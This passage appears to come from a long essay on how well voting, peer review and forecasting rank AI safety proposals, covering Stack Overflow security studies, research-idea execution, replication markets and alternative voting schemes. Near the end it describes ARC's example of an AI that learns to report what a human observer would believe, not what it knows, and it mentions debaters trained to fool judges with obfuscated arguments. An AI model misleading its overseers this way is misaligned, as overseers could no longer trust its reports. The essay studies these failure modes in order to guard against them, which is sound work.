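Insecure answers had higher average scores, but the significance tests don't support the conclusion that voters preferred them. Chen and colleagues used a test that compares the answers' ranks instead of their averages, so a few very high scores can't dominate the result. They also calculated Cliff's delta, which measures how often an answer from one group scores higher than an answer from the other. A value of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and 1 means every answer in one group scores higher than every answer in the other.

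| Measure | Secure answers, mean | Insecure answers, mean | p-value | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 14 | 0.97 | not reported |
| Views of the page | 18,713 | 36,580 | 0.0015 | 0.10 |
| Comments | 2 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Reputation of the person answering | 18,654 | 14,678 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The test found no sign of a difference in score (p = 0.97), so the gap in the averages must come from a small number of insecure answers with very high scores. For a typical pair of answers, the scores give almost no indication of which one is secure. This is still a bad result for voting, but because votes were uninformative, not because they favoured insecure answers.

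The pages with insecure answers also had about twice as many views. More readers cast more votes, so this could explain much of the gap in average scores, though votes may also have attracted some of those readers. The difference in views was statistically significant, but a Cliff's delta of 0.10 means that a randomly chosen insecure answer would be on a more viewed page than a randomly chosen secure one only about 55% of the time.

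Age has a similarly small effect. Insecure answers tended to be older (p = 0.02, Cliff's delta = 0.07), so they had more time to collect votes. Some had also been reasonable when written. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, six used MD5, which computes a digital fingerprint for data, and four used an old version of the TLS protocol for secure connections. The researchers date the discovery that these were broken to 2011 and 2012. Early voters upvoted the answers before the flaws were known, and their votes remained afterwards. The number of new answers recommending MD5 peaked in 2014, two years after attackers had exploited its weakness.

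In one category, code for generating random numbers, the insecure answers did score significantly higher (21 against 1, p = 0.04). But this category had only about 30 answers, and the researchers tested five categories separately, so one result of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Reputation and accepted answers

Stack Overflow calls users with at least 20,000 reputation points "trusted users" and lets them edit other people's posts. Of the 208 answers these users wrote, 71 (34%) were insecure. The paper's introduction gives different counts (26 out of 72) but a similar share.

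It is worrying that a third of the answers from the site's most respected members were insecure, but the share was higher among everyone else. Subtracting the trusted users' answers from the totals leaves 573 insecure answers out of 1,221, or 47%. High reputation was therefore some evidence that an answer was secure, though far from a guarantee. The difference may be less solid than it looks, because some users wrote several of the answers and many answers contain nearly the same code.

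Reputation is probably a poor guide here because people can earn it on any topic. One user with 17,700 points, an expert on Android phones, posted nine insecure code snippets, apparently without realising it. Karma on LessWrong has the same weakness, and the Alignment Forum's separate score only partly removes it, because an expert in interpretability may know little about training by debate.

The person who asked a question on Stack Overflow can also mark one answer as accepted. Of the 536 accepted answers, 45% were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample, so acceptance did not help identify secure answers.

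### Why the flaws survived

Programmers usually come to Stack Overflow because something doesn't work. If a program fails to connect to a server because it can't verify the server's certificate, setting it to trust every certificate makes the error disappear but also removes the protection the certificate provides. Voters who rewarded this advice were judging whether the code ran.

In the largest group of insecure snippets, 32 answers gave nearly the same advice about these connections, and 25 of them had no warning in the answer or its comments. Of the other seven, one warned readers not to use the code in a real product, and six had a comment that mentioned the vulnerability. Askers accepted 13 of the 32 answers, and pages with insecure answers about such connections had about 37,000 views on average. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier research that found insecure code from Stack Overflow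 in 196,403 Android apps.

The study covered only Java code that appeared more than once, and the researchers treated any code that broke none of their rules as secure, so some "secure" answers may have had other flaws. Security is also only one property of an answer, and votes may be a good guide to whether code runs.

Voters on a forum for safety proposals care about safety, so they are less likely than Stack Overflow voters to ignore it in favour of convenience. But the flaws on Stack Overflow were unusually easy to check. In the ten mixed groups that Chen and colleagues examined, the insecure code differed from the secure code only in the settings it passed to the same security tools. Someone who knew the rule could have settled an argument by pointing to the setting. A critic of a safety proposal such as debate often has no evidence that decisive.

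Readers may also pay less attention to votes than site designers expect. Van der Linden, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of surface features on choice of (in)secure answers*, ran an experiment with 1,188 people who read Stack Overflow threads without taking part in them. The researchers varied the detail of the explanations, the answers' scores, which answer was marked as accepted and whether the code was secure. More detailed explanations affected which answers people chose, but scores and accepted marks had no significant effect. Participants' reasons suggested that an answer's appearance gave them false confidence in it.

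This fits the evidence that real voters follow visible scores only loosely, though choosing an answer to use is different from voting on one. It also means a low score might not be much of a warning. On a real site, the score still determines which answers people see first, but once readers open a long, detailed safety proposal, the detail may influence them more than the score.

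## Proposals followed through to their results

Researchers who checked votes on Stack Overflow could find flaws by reading the code. A proposal is only a plan, so the closest equivalent is to carry it out and see how well it works. That can take months of skilled work, and few studies have done it for enough proposals to show whether earlier ratings predicted the results.

### Forty-three ideas carried out

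In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the research ideas that expert reviewers preferred led to better research. They followed 43 ideas for research on language models, which the reviewers had scored in an earlier study. The reviewers had preferred ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to those from human researchers.

1. Each of 43 researchers chose topics they wanted to work on. The team gave each of them a random idea from those topics without revealing its source. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI system 24.
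2. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as the data, but not the method itself. On average they spent 103 hours.
3. A panel of 58 experts, who didn't know the ideas' sources either, reviewed the papers and code. Each project received four or five reviews, on a form much like the earlier one.

The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the correlation between an idea's scores before and after someone carried it out.

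| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Correlation | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas lost about 2.0 points overall and the human ideas lost 0.6. The AI ideas started 0.8 points ahead and finished 0.6 behind, although with so few projects the final gap could be due to chance. The first reviewers evidently overrated the AI ideas as a group. Current models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so scores for their ideas may not drop as much.

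For a ranking, the correlations matter more than the averages. The overall scores before and after execution correlated at 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Choosing ideas by their first scores would have been barely better than choosing at random for the human ideas, and no better for the AI ideas. The effectiveness scores, which come closest to measuring whether a method works, were hardly more useful.

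These correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly −0.32 to 0.57 for the human ideas and −0.48 to 0.32 for the AI ideas, so the early scores of human ideas could still be moderately informative. Noisy ratings also pull a correlation towards zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability before} \times \text{reliability after}}$$

Suppose a single review has a reliability of 0.25, which is typical of the Norwegian grant reviews. An average of four reviews then has a reliability of 0.57. If the average ratings before and after execution both had this reliability, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.29.

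The ideas may also have differed little in quality. All were prompting techniques (ways of wording or structuring a model's instructions) that one person could test in three months. Their average final scores, 3.4 and 4.0, fall between "clear rejection" and "OK but not good enough" on the review form. If most of the ideas were about equally mediocre, reviewers had few differences to predict. The study of NIH applications had the same problem because it included only applications that had won funding.

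Only six of the projects were about safety, two from humans and four from the AI system. They included prompts that defend a model against attacks and a system that imitates removing knowledge from a model. Six projects are too few to show whether reviewers judge safety ideas better or worse than other ideas.

### What reviewers noticed afterwards

Before execution, many reviewers assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an AI idea could make a solid paper, but that this was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Once there were results, almost every reviewer considered them. One gave a low score because an elaborate method for producing empathetic replies did little better than a basic prompt.

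Reviewers also noticed problems they had rarely mentioned before: missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual ways of measuring success, high computing costs and results that might not generalise. They could probably have raised some of these objections from the plan alone, since a plan usually names the methods it will compare and how it will measure them. Seeing a finished experiment seems to have made reviewers look harder, as well as giving them new evidence.

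Some of the AI ideas had looked good because they included work that nobody was going to do. They often called for experts or native speakers to judge a model's answers, and one reviewer had praised such a plan as a possible major contribution. In six projects, all of them AI ideas, the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. Leaving these six out did not change the main results, so the substitution explains only a small part of the drop. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist, which a careful critic could have discovered by searching for it.

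Poor execution could also have made good ideas look bad. The reviewers gave both groups about 6.5 out of 10 for faithfulness to the original idea and identical average scores for code quality. But people spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas. Si and colleagues expect some such variation in a small sample, but it could have lowered the AI ideas' scores slightly.

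### Predicting which method will win

Overall ratings combine several judgements, so reviewers might do better with a narrower question. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had people and AI models predict which of two methods from conference papers had won on more benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score). The two methods might be, for example, different ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training.

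Twenty-five experts, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs on language processing, spending about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote in each group of five was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search for related papers, and it was right 64.4% of the time.

With 45 pairs, this is a difference between 22 correct answers and 29, so the size of the system's lead is uncertain. The experts' result is still discouraging. The best expert on each topic got 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues picked these people by their scores on the same questions, and the best of five people guessing at random on nine questions would get about 69% on average. The experts' individual answers matched their panel's majority 75% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected from five people tossing coins.

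Complicated mathematics often misled the experts into choosing the worse method, while the fine-tuned system mostly avoided this mistake. Adding a famous lab's name to the losing method's description did not mislead the system either, unlike the AI reviewers whose ratings rose when told an author was famous. Fine-tuning was essential, since the general-purpose models the team tested did no better than guessing.

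The experts might have done better on the other pairs, because the 45 were a difficult subset. The system reached 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs from several areas of AI. Judging these pairs is probably easier than ranking new proposals, because both methods in each pair came from a published paper, and ideas that fail completely often go unpublished. But the system also got 63.6% on pairs from 35 unpublished projects in Si's study, so the written ideas seem to have contained some information about their results that the first reviewers' scores did not capture.

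In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, with each prediction about a single benchmark. A small model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1% after training, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. A model got credit for a pair only if it chose the right method in both orders. Mule and colleagues put chance at 25% under this rule, which is correct for a model that guesses afresh each time, but a model that guessed at random and kept the same choice when the order changed would get 50%.

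On 705 pairs from fields outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, the trained versions of the same small model scored between 29% and 49%, and GPT-5 scored at most 46%. These scores may be no better than consistent guessing, so a forecaster that works well in one field may be useless in another. Mule and colleagues did not test human experts.

One trained version was right 71% of the time on language processing, but its explanations were superficial, such as that a method was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates. A site could use its verdicts to sort proposals, but the explanations would not help authors improve them.

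### Planning experiments with feedback

A person or model that can run experiments doesn't have to get everything right in advance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI development tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. A model or human expert chose an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model or expert saw the result before choosing the next one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) as efficient as the best expert on each task, meaning it needed less than half the computation to reach the same score.

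Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments. The models read a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones from the same run. Repeating the previous score gives an error of 0.61 on the study's measure, and even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21 because the same experiment can produce slightly different scores. The models closed about half of the gap between these two figures, and newer models generally did better.

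AI systems can therefore be very good at judging what to try next when they have a clear score and fresh results on the same problem, but voters ranking safety proposals usually have neither. The tasks also gave the AI systems a problem to work on, whereas a ranking of proposals is largely meant to help people choose one.

### Betting on replications

Pooled peer judgement has a better record at predicting whether published findings will replicate. In a replication, researchers repeat a study with new participants, usually many more than the original had. Before the results come out, other researchers can estimate the chance that each finding will replicate, or bet on it in a prediction market. A contract pays one token if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.7 roughly means traders think the chance is 70%.

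*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects that used both methods. A forecast counted as correct if it gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. The last column shows how often someone would have been right by always guessing the more common outcome in that project.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct | Always guessing the commoner outcome |
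|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Classic and recent psychology | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

The last column is a necessary check because replications in social psychology succeed so rarely that always betting on failure would be right 75% of the time, according to Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021). Across all 103 findings, where successes and failures were almost equally common, the markets did much better than a fixed guess, but in economics they did no better than one.

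Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.58, and average survey answers at 0.56. Both overestimated how many findings would replicate. The markets implied 63%, but only 49% did. The prices were therefore too high as probabilities, though this may not affect the ranking.

A later experiment used market prices to choose which studies to replicate, much as a funder uses a ranking to choose proposals. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 studies would replicate. The team then replicated the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two others chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. Across the 26 replications, prices correlated with outcomes at 0.51. The correlation would probably have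 been lower across all 41 studies, since most of those tested had the highest or lowest prices.

Two studies from 2026 found that forecasts were still informative, though sometimes less so. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues compared forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Both markets and structured group discussions ranked a finding that replicated above one that didn't about 76% of the time. Three automated methods from the same research programme were not consistently effective, according to Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

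The other study, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), found weaker correlations of 0.43 for markets and 0.26 for surveys. With 28 replications, the survey figure could easily be due to chance. Chandrashekar and colleagues recommend using forecasts to supplement replications rather than replace them.

### Why replication forecasts did better

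The most important difference is probably that the forecasters had data, while Si's first reviewers had only a description of something that nobody had tried. The forecasters could read the original paper, the plan for the replication and the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size. Gordon and colleagues found that the original findings' p-values were related to the replication outcomes, so a forecaster could learn something just from how strong the first result was. Some of this information may be easy to use, as *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people may not need expertise to assess some findings.

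Larger numbers of respondents also helped. The four projects that Gordon and colleagues combined collected about 72 survey answers per finding, enough to average out most of the noise in individual opinions, while Si's study had four or five reviews per finished project. But if Wen's experts really were right 50% of the time, a panel of 72 would have been no better than the panels of five.

Replication forecasters also had an exact question to answer, which was whether a particular effect would be statistically significant in the same direction as before. An exact question can't be enough to make forecasts accurate, because Wen's experts had one too and still did badly. About half the findings failed to replicate, so there were large differences to predict, while the prompting ideas may not have differed as much.

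Betting money seems to have mattered less. The survey averages correlated with outcomes almost as well as the market prices did, so a site could benefit from this kind of forecasting without a betting market, but its proposals would need some initial evidence and a clear test. Forecasters could reasonably estimate whether a result about alignment midtraining will hold in a different model, but they have much less evidence for judging how debate would behave in systems that don't exist.

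### Results for more capable systems

Nobody seems to have carried out a large set of safety proposals and compared the results with earlier rankings. The closest study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), measures only whether researchers agree. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 experiment proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before discussion, two researchers comparing proposals written for the same question preferred the same one only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about, but 49% across all judgements. *TASTE* uses researchers' preferences as its standard because work on the risks of future systems often has no ground truth.

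Carrying out such proposals on today's models would provide some evidence. A good benchmark result shows that people can implement the method, that it affects what the benchmark measures and, with the right comparisons, that it beats simpler methods. These tests seem hard to pass, since many ideas that reviewers liked in Si's study failed them.

A bad result is also informative, but not always decisive. If a defence against attacks fails on a current model, it does not do what it was designed to do. But a method such as debate may need capable participants, so a failure with weak models might not carry over to stronger ones. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, weaker AI judges did not benefit from the arguments as the human judges had.

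When a proposal is for much more capable systems, how much confidence a good result should add depends on how often a flawed proposal would get the same result. Suppose that out of 100 proposals, 20 are sound, 40 have a flaw that shows up in current models, and 40 have a flaw that will show up only in more capable ones. Suppose also that 90% of the sound proposals do well on a benchmark, as do 30% of those with a flaw that shows up in current models. The proposals whose flaws appear only later also do well 90% of the time, because their flaws don't affect current models.

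| Type of proposal | Number | Do well on the benchmark | Share of those that do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 | 18 | 27% |
| Flaw shows in current models | 40 | 12 | 18% |
| Flaw shows only in more capable models | 40 | 36 | 55% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The benchmark removes most of the proposals with visible flaws, yet the share of sound ones rises only from 20% to 27%. Even if more benchmarks of the same kind removed the rest, there would still be twice as many flawed proposals as sound ones. A system that predicted benchmark results perfectly would have the same limit.

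Researchers also have to choose what to measure, and a poor choice can hide even an existing flaw. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of their tasks, so models had to choose how to measure their own progress. Efficiency fell by about half for the two models they tested, although this could be chance with so few tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 usually built its own tests from its training data, and these often predicted the real score poorly.

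A test of a particular assumption can reveal more than another general benchmark, as Baines and colleagues' test did for alignment midtraining. For debate, researchers could train current systems specifically to win with obfuscated arguments and see whether judges notice. If the judges were fooled, that would be strong evidence of a flaw, but even if they weren't, a more capable debater might still fool them.

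## Changes to voting and review, and how to test them

A serious flaw can leave a ranking unchanged because nobody reports it, or because few voters change their votes after somebody does. Changes to voting can fix only the second problem. Most trials of changes to voting or review have measured agreement with an expert panel, because few proposals have known results.

### Voting for the worst proposals

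When a site averages scores, the few people who noticed a fatal flaw have little effect on the average. In *High-Speed Idea Filtering with the Bag of Lemons*, Klein and Garcia (2015) instead gave each person a fixed number of tokens ("lemons") to put on the worst ideas.

The test used 48 ideas for making a university research lab more productive. An expert committee had already judged 19 of them to be good or excellent. Past and present lab members formed three matched groups of about 20 people each. Members of the first group rated every idea from 1 to 5. In the second, each member distributed 10 stars among the ideas they thought most likely to be excellent. In the third, each member distributed 10 lemons among the ideas they thought least likely to be excellent. Everyone could earn money for accuracy, and nobody could see how the others voted.

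| Method | Accuracy | Average time per person |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lemons for the worst ideas | 0.89 | 24 minutes |
| Rating every idea from 1 to 5 | 0.74 | 75 minutes |
| Ten stars for the best ideas | 0.62 | 25 minutes |

Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen good idea ranks above a randomly chosen weaker one, so guessing would score 0.5. Giving voters a limited number of lemons to mark the worst ideas was more accurate than ordinary ratings and took a third of the time. Giving them stars to mark the best ideas was just as fast but was the least accurate method, so the limited number of tokens can't explain the improvement. Klein and Garcia think lemons work better because an excellent idea has to be good in every respect, while a voter can rule out a bad one after spotting a single serious defect.

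That reasoning suits safety proposals because one fatal flaw is enough to make a plan fail. Lemons also give more influence to a minority who notice a flaw. In the earlier example, the 20% of reviewers who noticed one could not pull the proposal's average below that of a sound proposal. In a group of twenty reviewers, about four would notice the flaw. If each gave the flawed proposal two lemons, it would get eight, while the sound one might get two or three from people who found it dull.

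The trial measured agreement with one committee, and lab members know a lot about what slows down their own lab. On a forum without cash rewards for accuracy, voters could also easily use lemons to attack a rival's work. A site could reduce this risk by requiring a written critique with every lemon.

Later studies mostly support the method. *When Crowds Give You Lemons* (Lykourentzou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) combined it with a display that showed voters a wider variety of ideas. This version removed half the ideas and kept 94% of the best ones. *Crowd-sourced idea filtering with Bag of Lemons* (Lukumon and Klein, 2023) reported experiments with 850 people and found that accuracy depends on how many tokens each voter gets. A forum would have to find a suitable number for itself.

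Grouping similar ideas may also help. Banken, Seeber and Maier (2019), in *Comparing Pineapples with Lilikois*, had 66 online workers strike out bad ideas for virtual reality apps, shown five at a time. Workers who saw similar ideas together were more accurate and found the task easier than workers who saw random sets. However, the similar sets contained only entertainment apps, which may be easier to judge, while the random sets drew from all the categories.

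### Ranking instead of scoring

A harsh reader and a generous one can give the same proposals very different scores but put them in the same order. Asking readers to rank proposals instead of scoring them therefore removes differences in how they use the scale.

Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, simulated a conference with 6,538 papers to test how much it would help to adjust average scores using each reviewer's ranking of the papers assigned to them. When the simulated reviewers were moderately biased (up to two points too harsh or too generous), the adjustment reduced the typical error from 0.85 to 0.75. When the reviewers had no such bias, it raised the error slightly, from 0.59 to 0.61.

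Real reviewers may be closer to the second case. Hesselberg and colleagues found that little of the disagreement among Norwegian grant reviewers came from some reviewers being harsher or more generous overall, so most of that disagreement would remain in rankings.

Ranking may still save time. In another simulation, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) assumed that a reader needs about an hour to rank ten short summaries, but 15 minutes to score one. With the same total hours, ranking placed in the top quarter 81% of the papers that belonged there, compared with 76% for scoring.

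Peer ranking has been tried on real proposals at the ALMA observatory, where astronomers who apply for telescope time rank each other's applications in sets of ten. Arbuzov and colleagues report that over five rounds and more than 8,000 applications, these rankings showed the same general trends as the expert panels' had. Individual rankings varied about as much as panel members' scores did before discussion. ALMA also began hiding applicants' names at the same time, which makes the comparison with panels less certain. Telescope applications describe work that hasn't been done yet, so this evidence is closer to ranking safety proposals than most conference data is.

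### Authors' rankings of their own work

Authors often know which of their papers is weakest, but they have little reason to tell reviewers. Under the Isotonic Mechanism, which the statistician Weijie Su proposed in 2021, each author ranks their own papers, and the conference changes the review scores as little as possible to fit that order.

Suppose an author's four papers receive scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author thinks the third paper is better than the second. The mechanism averages the two scores that conflict with the author's order, giving 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. Under certain assumptions about what authors want, their best strategy is to rank their papers honestly.

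In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected rankings of 2,592 papers from 1,342 authors, after promising that the rankings would not affect any decisions. Papers that authors ranked first scored 4.80 on average and those ranked last scored 4.50, a small but real difference. For 42% of authors, the last-ranked paper scored at least as well as the first-ranked one.

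To test the mechanism, the researchers took one review score per paper, adjusted it using the authors' rankings, and compared the original and adjusted scores with the average of the paper's other reviews. The adjusted scores were closer. Accuracy improved most for authors with many papers, because a longer list gives the mechanism more information. A fairer version, which splits long lists by topic, still reduced the squared error by about 21% (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Rejoinder*).

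This test can't measure the benefit that would matter most for safety, which is lowering the scores of papers with fatal flaws that every reviewer missed. If an author knows about such a flaw and ranks the paper last, the mechanism lowers its score, but the test counts this as a mistake because the other reviewers still like the paper.

Authors may also behave differently once their rankings count. Only 59% said they would probably give the same ranking if it affected decisions. An author trying to maximise acceptances could rank a paper likely to be accepted below a borderline one to improve the borderline one's chances. *Rejoinder* mentions other motives, such as helping a student who is about to graduate. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) reports that ICML 2026 has since adopted the rankings to flag papers whose review scores conflict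 with them. Su and colleagues describe a randomised experiment there on the effect of list length.

Few people have several safety proposals under review at once, so a small forum would gain little from asking authors to rank their own. It could instead ask each author which assumption in the proposal they trust least, and show the answer to critics. That would point critics to a likely weakness, though authors could name a minor one.

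### Correcting votes already cast

A site that keeps a history of its votes can try to remove herding and position bias afterwards. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, estimate how people would have voted if every answer had been in a comparable position with comparable earlier votes. Their model gives the probability that a vote is positive as

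$$P(\text{upvote}) = \sigma\left(q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1+D}\right)$$

Here *q* is the answer's quality, *R* is the share of earlier votes that were positive, *L* is the answer's relative length, and *D* is its place on the page, with 1 at the top. The function σ turns the total into a probability. The method estimates *λ* (herding) and *β* (position bias) from the history of the whole site, then gives extra credit for upvotes that these biases made less likely. If two answers each receive three upvotes, one while in first place and the other while in second, the method rates the one in second place slightly higher (0.486 against 0.466).

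Liu and colleagues applied this correction to 120 Stack Exchange communities. They had no record of the answers' true quality, so they used two stand-ins, how positive the comments on an answer were and how helpful the AI model GPT-4o rated it. With either stand-in, the corrected ranking beat both the raw vote count and an earlier correction method in about three quarters of the communities.

The gains were modest. On the politics site, the correlation with GPT-4o's ranking rose from 0.08 to 0.26, so the share of answer pairs ranked in the same order rose from roughly 54% to 63%. On MathOverflow, a site for research mathematics, that share rose only from about 55% to 57%. Both stand-ins can also be affected by the biases that the method tries to remove, because people who write comments have usually seen the score, and GPT-4o read the comments before it judged the answers.

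A small safety forum probably has too few votes for this. The politics site had about 17 votes per answer, while many safety proposals get only a handful.

### Hiding totals until people vote

Preventing herding is simpler than correcting it. A site can hide a proposal's vote total from each reader until that reader has voted or chosen to abstain. This makes a large difference in the cascade model, because secret votes keep adding information after public votes have stopped adding any.

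Hiding vote totals probably helps much less in practice, because voters follow visible scores only loosely, and hiding the totals did not improve choices in the course experiment by Celis and colleagues. It also does little if the site still sorts by score. Hacker News, a technology forum, stopped showing comment scores in 2011 but still used them to order comments, so readers can still guess which ones are popular.

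Hidden totals make it harder for readers to decide what deserves their time, and some people will cast a careless vote just to see the result. A forum can limit these problems by hiding totals for only the first week or two and showing proposals in random order during that time. It could also let people change their vote after seeing the total, and record both votes. Comparing them would show how much people move towards the majority.

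### The "surprisingly popular" rule

Independent voting doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule in 2017 that can sometimes recover the right answer from an informed minority. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

For example, many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree. People who know it is Harrisburg also expect many others to say Philadelphia. Nearly everyone therefore predicts few votes for Harrisburg, so it can get more votes than predicted even if only a minority choose it. In tests on general knowledge, medical images and art prices, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

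Suppose ten people vote on whether a safety proposal has a fatal flaw:

| Group | People | Vote | Predicted share of "flawed" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the flaw | 7 | Sound | 10% |
| Found the flaw | 3 | Flawed | 25% |

The average prediction is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 25% = 14.5%. The actual share is 30%, so "flawed" is surprisingly popular and the rule chooses it, although the majority voted "sound".

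The numbers could be the same if the three people were wrong, because someone who has misread a proposal may also think they have seen something others missed. The rule works better when an objection is already well known, because people who reject it can predict roughly how many others believe it. The rule is least reliable for a new objection, since the other voters don't know it exists.

Ten votes are also too few for a reliable comparison. Even if exactly 14.5% of the community would vote "flawed", three or more out of ten voters would do so about 17% of the time. A small forum would do better to treat a surprisingly large minority as a reason to ask those voters for their evidence, which adds one question per vote.

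### Checklists, training and specialists

A checklist is the simplest way to improve the search for flaws. It makes reviewers look for things they would otherwise skip, such as the omissions that AI reviewers missed in Litvak's test.

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested an online checklist called COBPeer. They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a paper on a randomised trial, gave them a short online course, and had each check one paper. The checklist had nine items. Eight covered information that a report of a medical trial should contain, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, and the ninth was whether the paper's main outcome matched the one registered in advance. Experienced specialists provided the correct answers.

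| | Early-career researchers with COBPeer | Usual journal review |
|---|---|---|
| Items classified correctly, out of 9 | 6.39 | 5.03 |
| Incomplete items reported | 86% | 20% |
| Complete items wrongly reported as incomplete | 39% | 23% |
| Changed outcomes reported | 61% | 11% |
| Unchanged outcomes wrongly reported as changed | 23% | 2% |

One beginner with a checklist found far more omissions than all of a paper's usual reviewers combined, but also raised more false alarms. The usual reviewers questioned 20% of the incomplete reporting items and 23% of the complete ones, so their comments on the eight items did not help identify which were incomplete. The comparison is a little unfair to them because nobody had asked them to check these items, and some may have noticed an omission without mentioning it.

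Earlier trials were less encouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 22 randomised trials at medical journals.

| Change | Trials or comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training reviewers | 5 | No improvement in the quality of reviews |
| Giving reviewers a checklist | 2 | No improvement in the final paper |
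| Adding a statistician | 2 | Better final papers, by 0.58 standard deviations |
| Telling reviewers that others will see their names | 7 | Slightly better reviews, but fewer recommendations to reject |
| Hiding authors' names | 6 | No effect on the quality of reviews or on rejections |

The two sets of checklist results are compatible, because Chauvin and colleagues counted the problems people found, while the earlier trials rated the final paper. An author may ignore a correct comment, or fix something that barely affects the paper's overall quality. The training trials, including the BMJ's, also mostly used editors' ratings of the reviews rather than error counts.

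The odds that a reviewer recommended rejection fell by almost half when reviews were signed. If 50% of anonymous reviewers would reject a paper, about 36% would do so knowing that others will see their names. Some reviewers may have become fairer, but others may not have wanted to offend a colleague. This could also happen on forums, where most critics post under a name that others recognise. A safety forum could let people report serious flaws anonymously and have a moderator check the reports.

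The evidence that adding a statistician improves review comes from two small trials, with 43 and 62 papers analysed. It still suggests that giving one reviewer a specific job may help more than giving everyone general advice. A safety forum could assign one reader to check whether a proposal's experiments support its claims, and another to list its unstated assumptions.

A checklist for safety proposals could start from published safety arguments. Buhl and colleagues set out the conditions that debate has to meet, so a reviewer could check whether a new debate proposal explains why each one holds. The checklist would catch known problems that authors forgot to address but miss problems the field hasn't thought of, and passing every item could make a proposal look safer than it is.

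### Prizes for counterexamples

Prizes give critics a reason to spend days looking for a flaw that may not exist, which they otherwise have little reason to do. The best-known example in safety research is a contest on eliciting latent knowledge that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran in early 2022.

ARC used the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault to illustrate the problem of training an AI to report what it knows. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but a person watching the screen will think it is still there.

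An obvious method is to train the AI on questions that people can answer. ARC's counterexample is that the AI might learn to say what a person watching the screen would believe. That strategy gives the right answer to every training question but fails when the camera misleads people.

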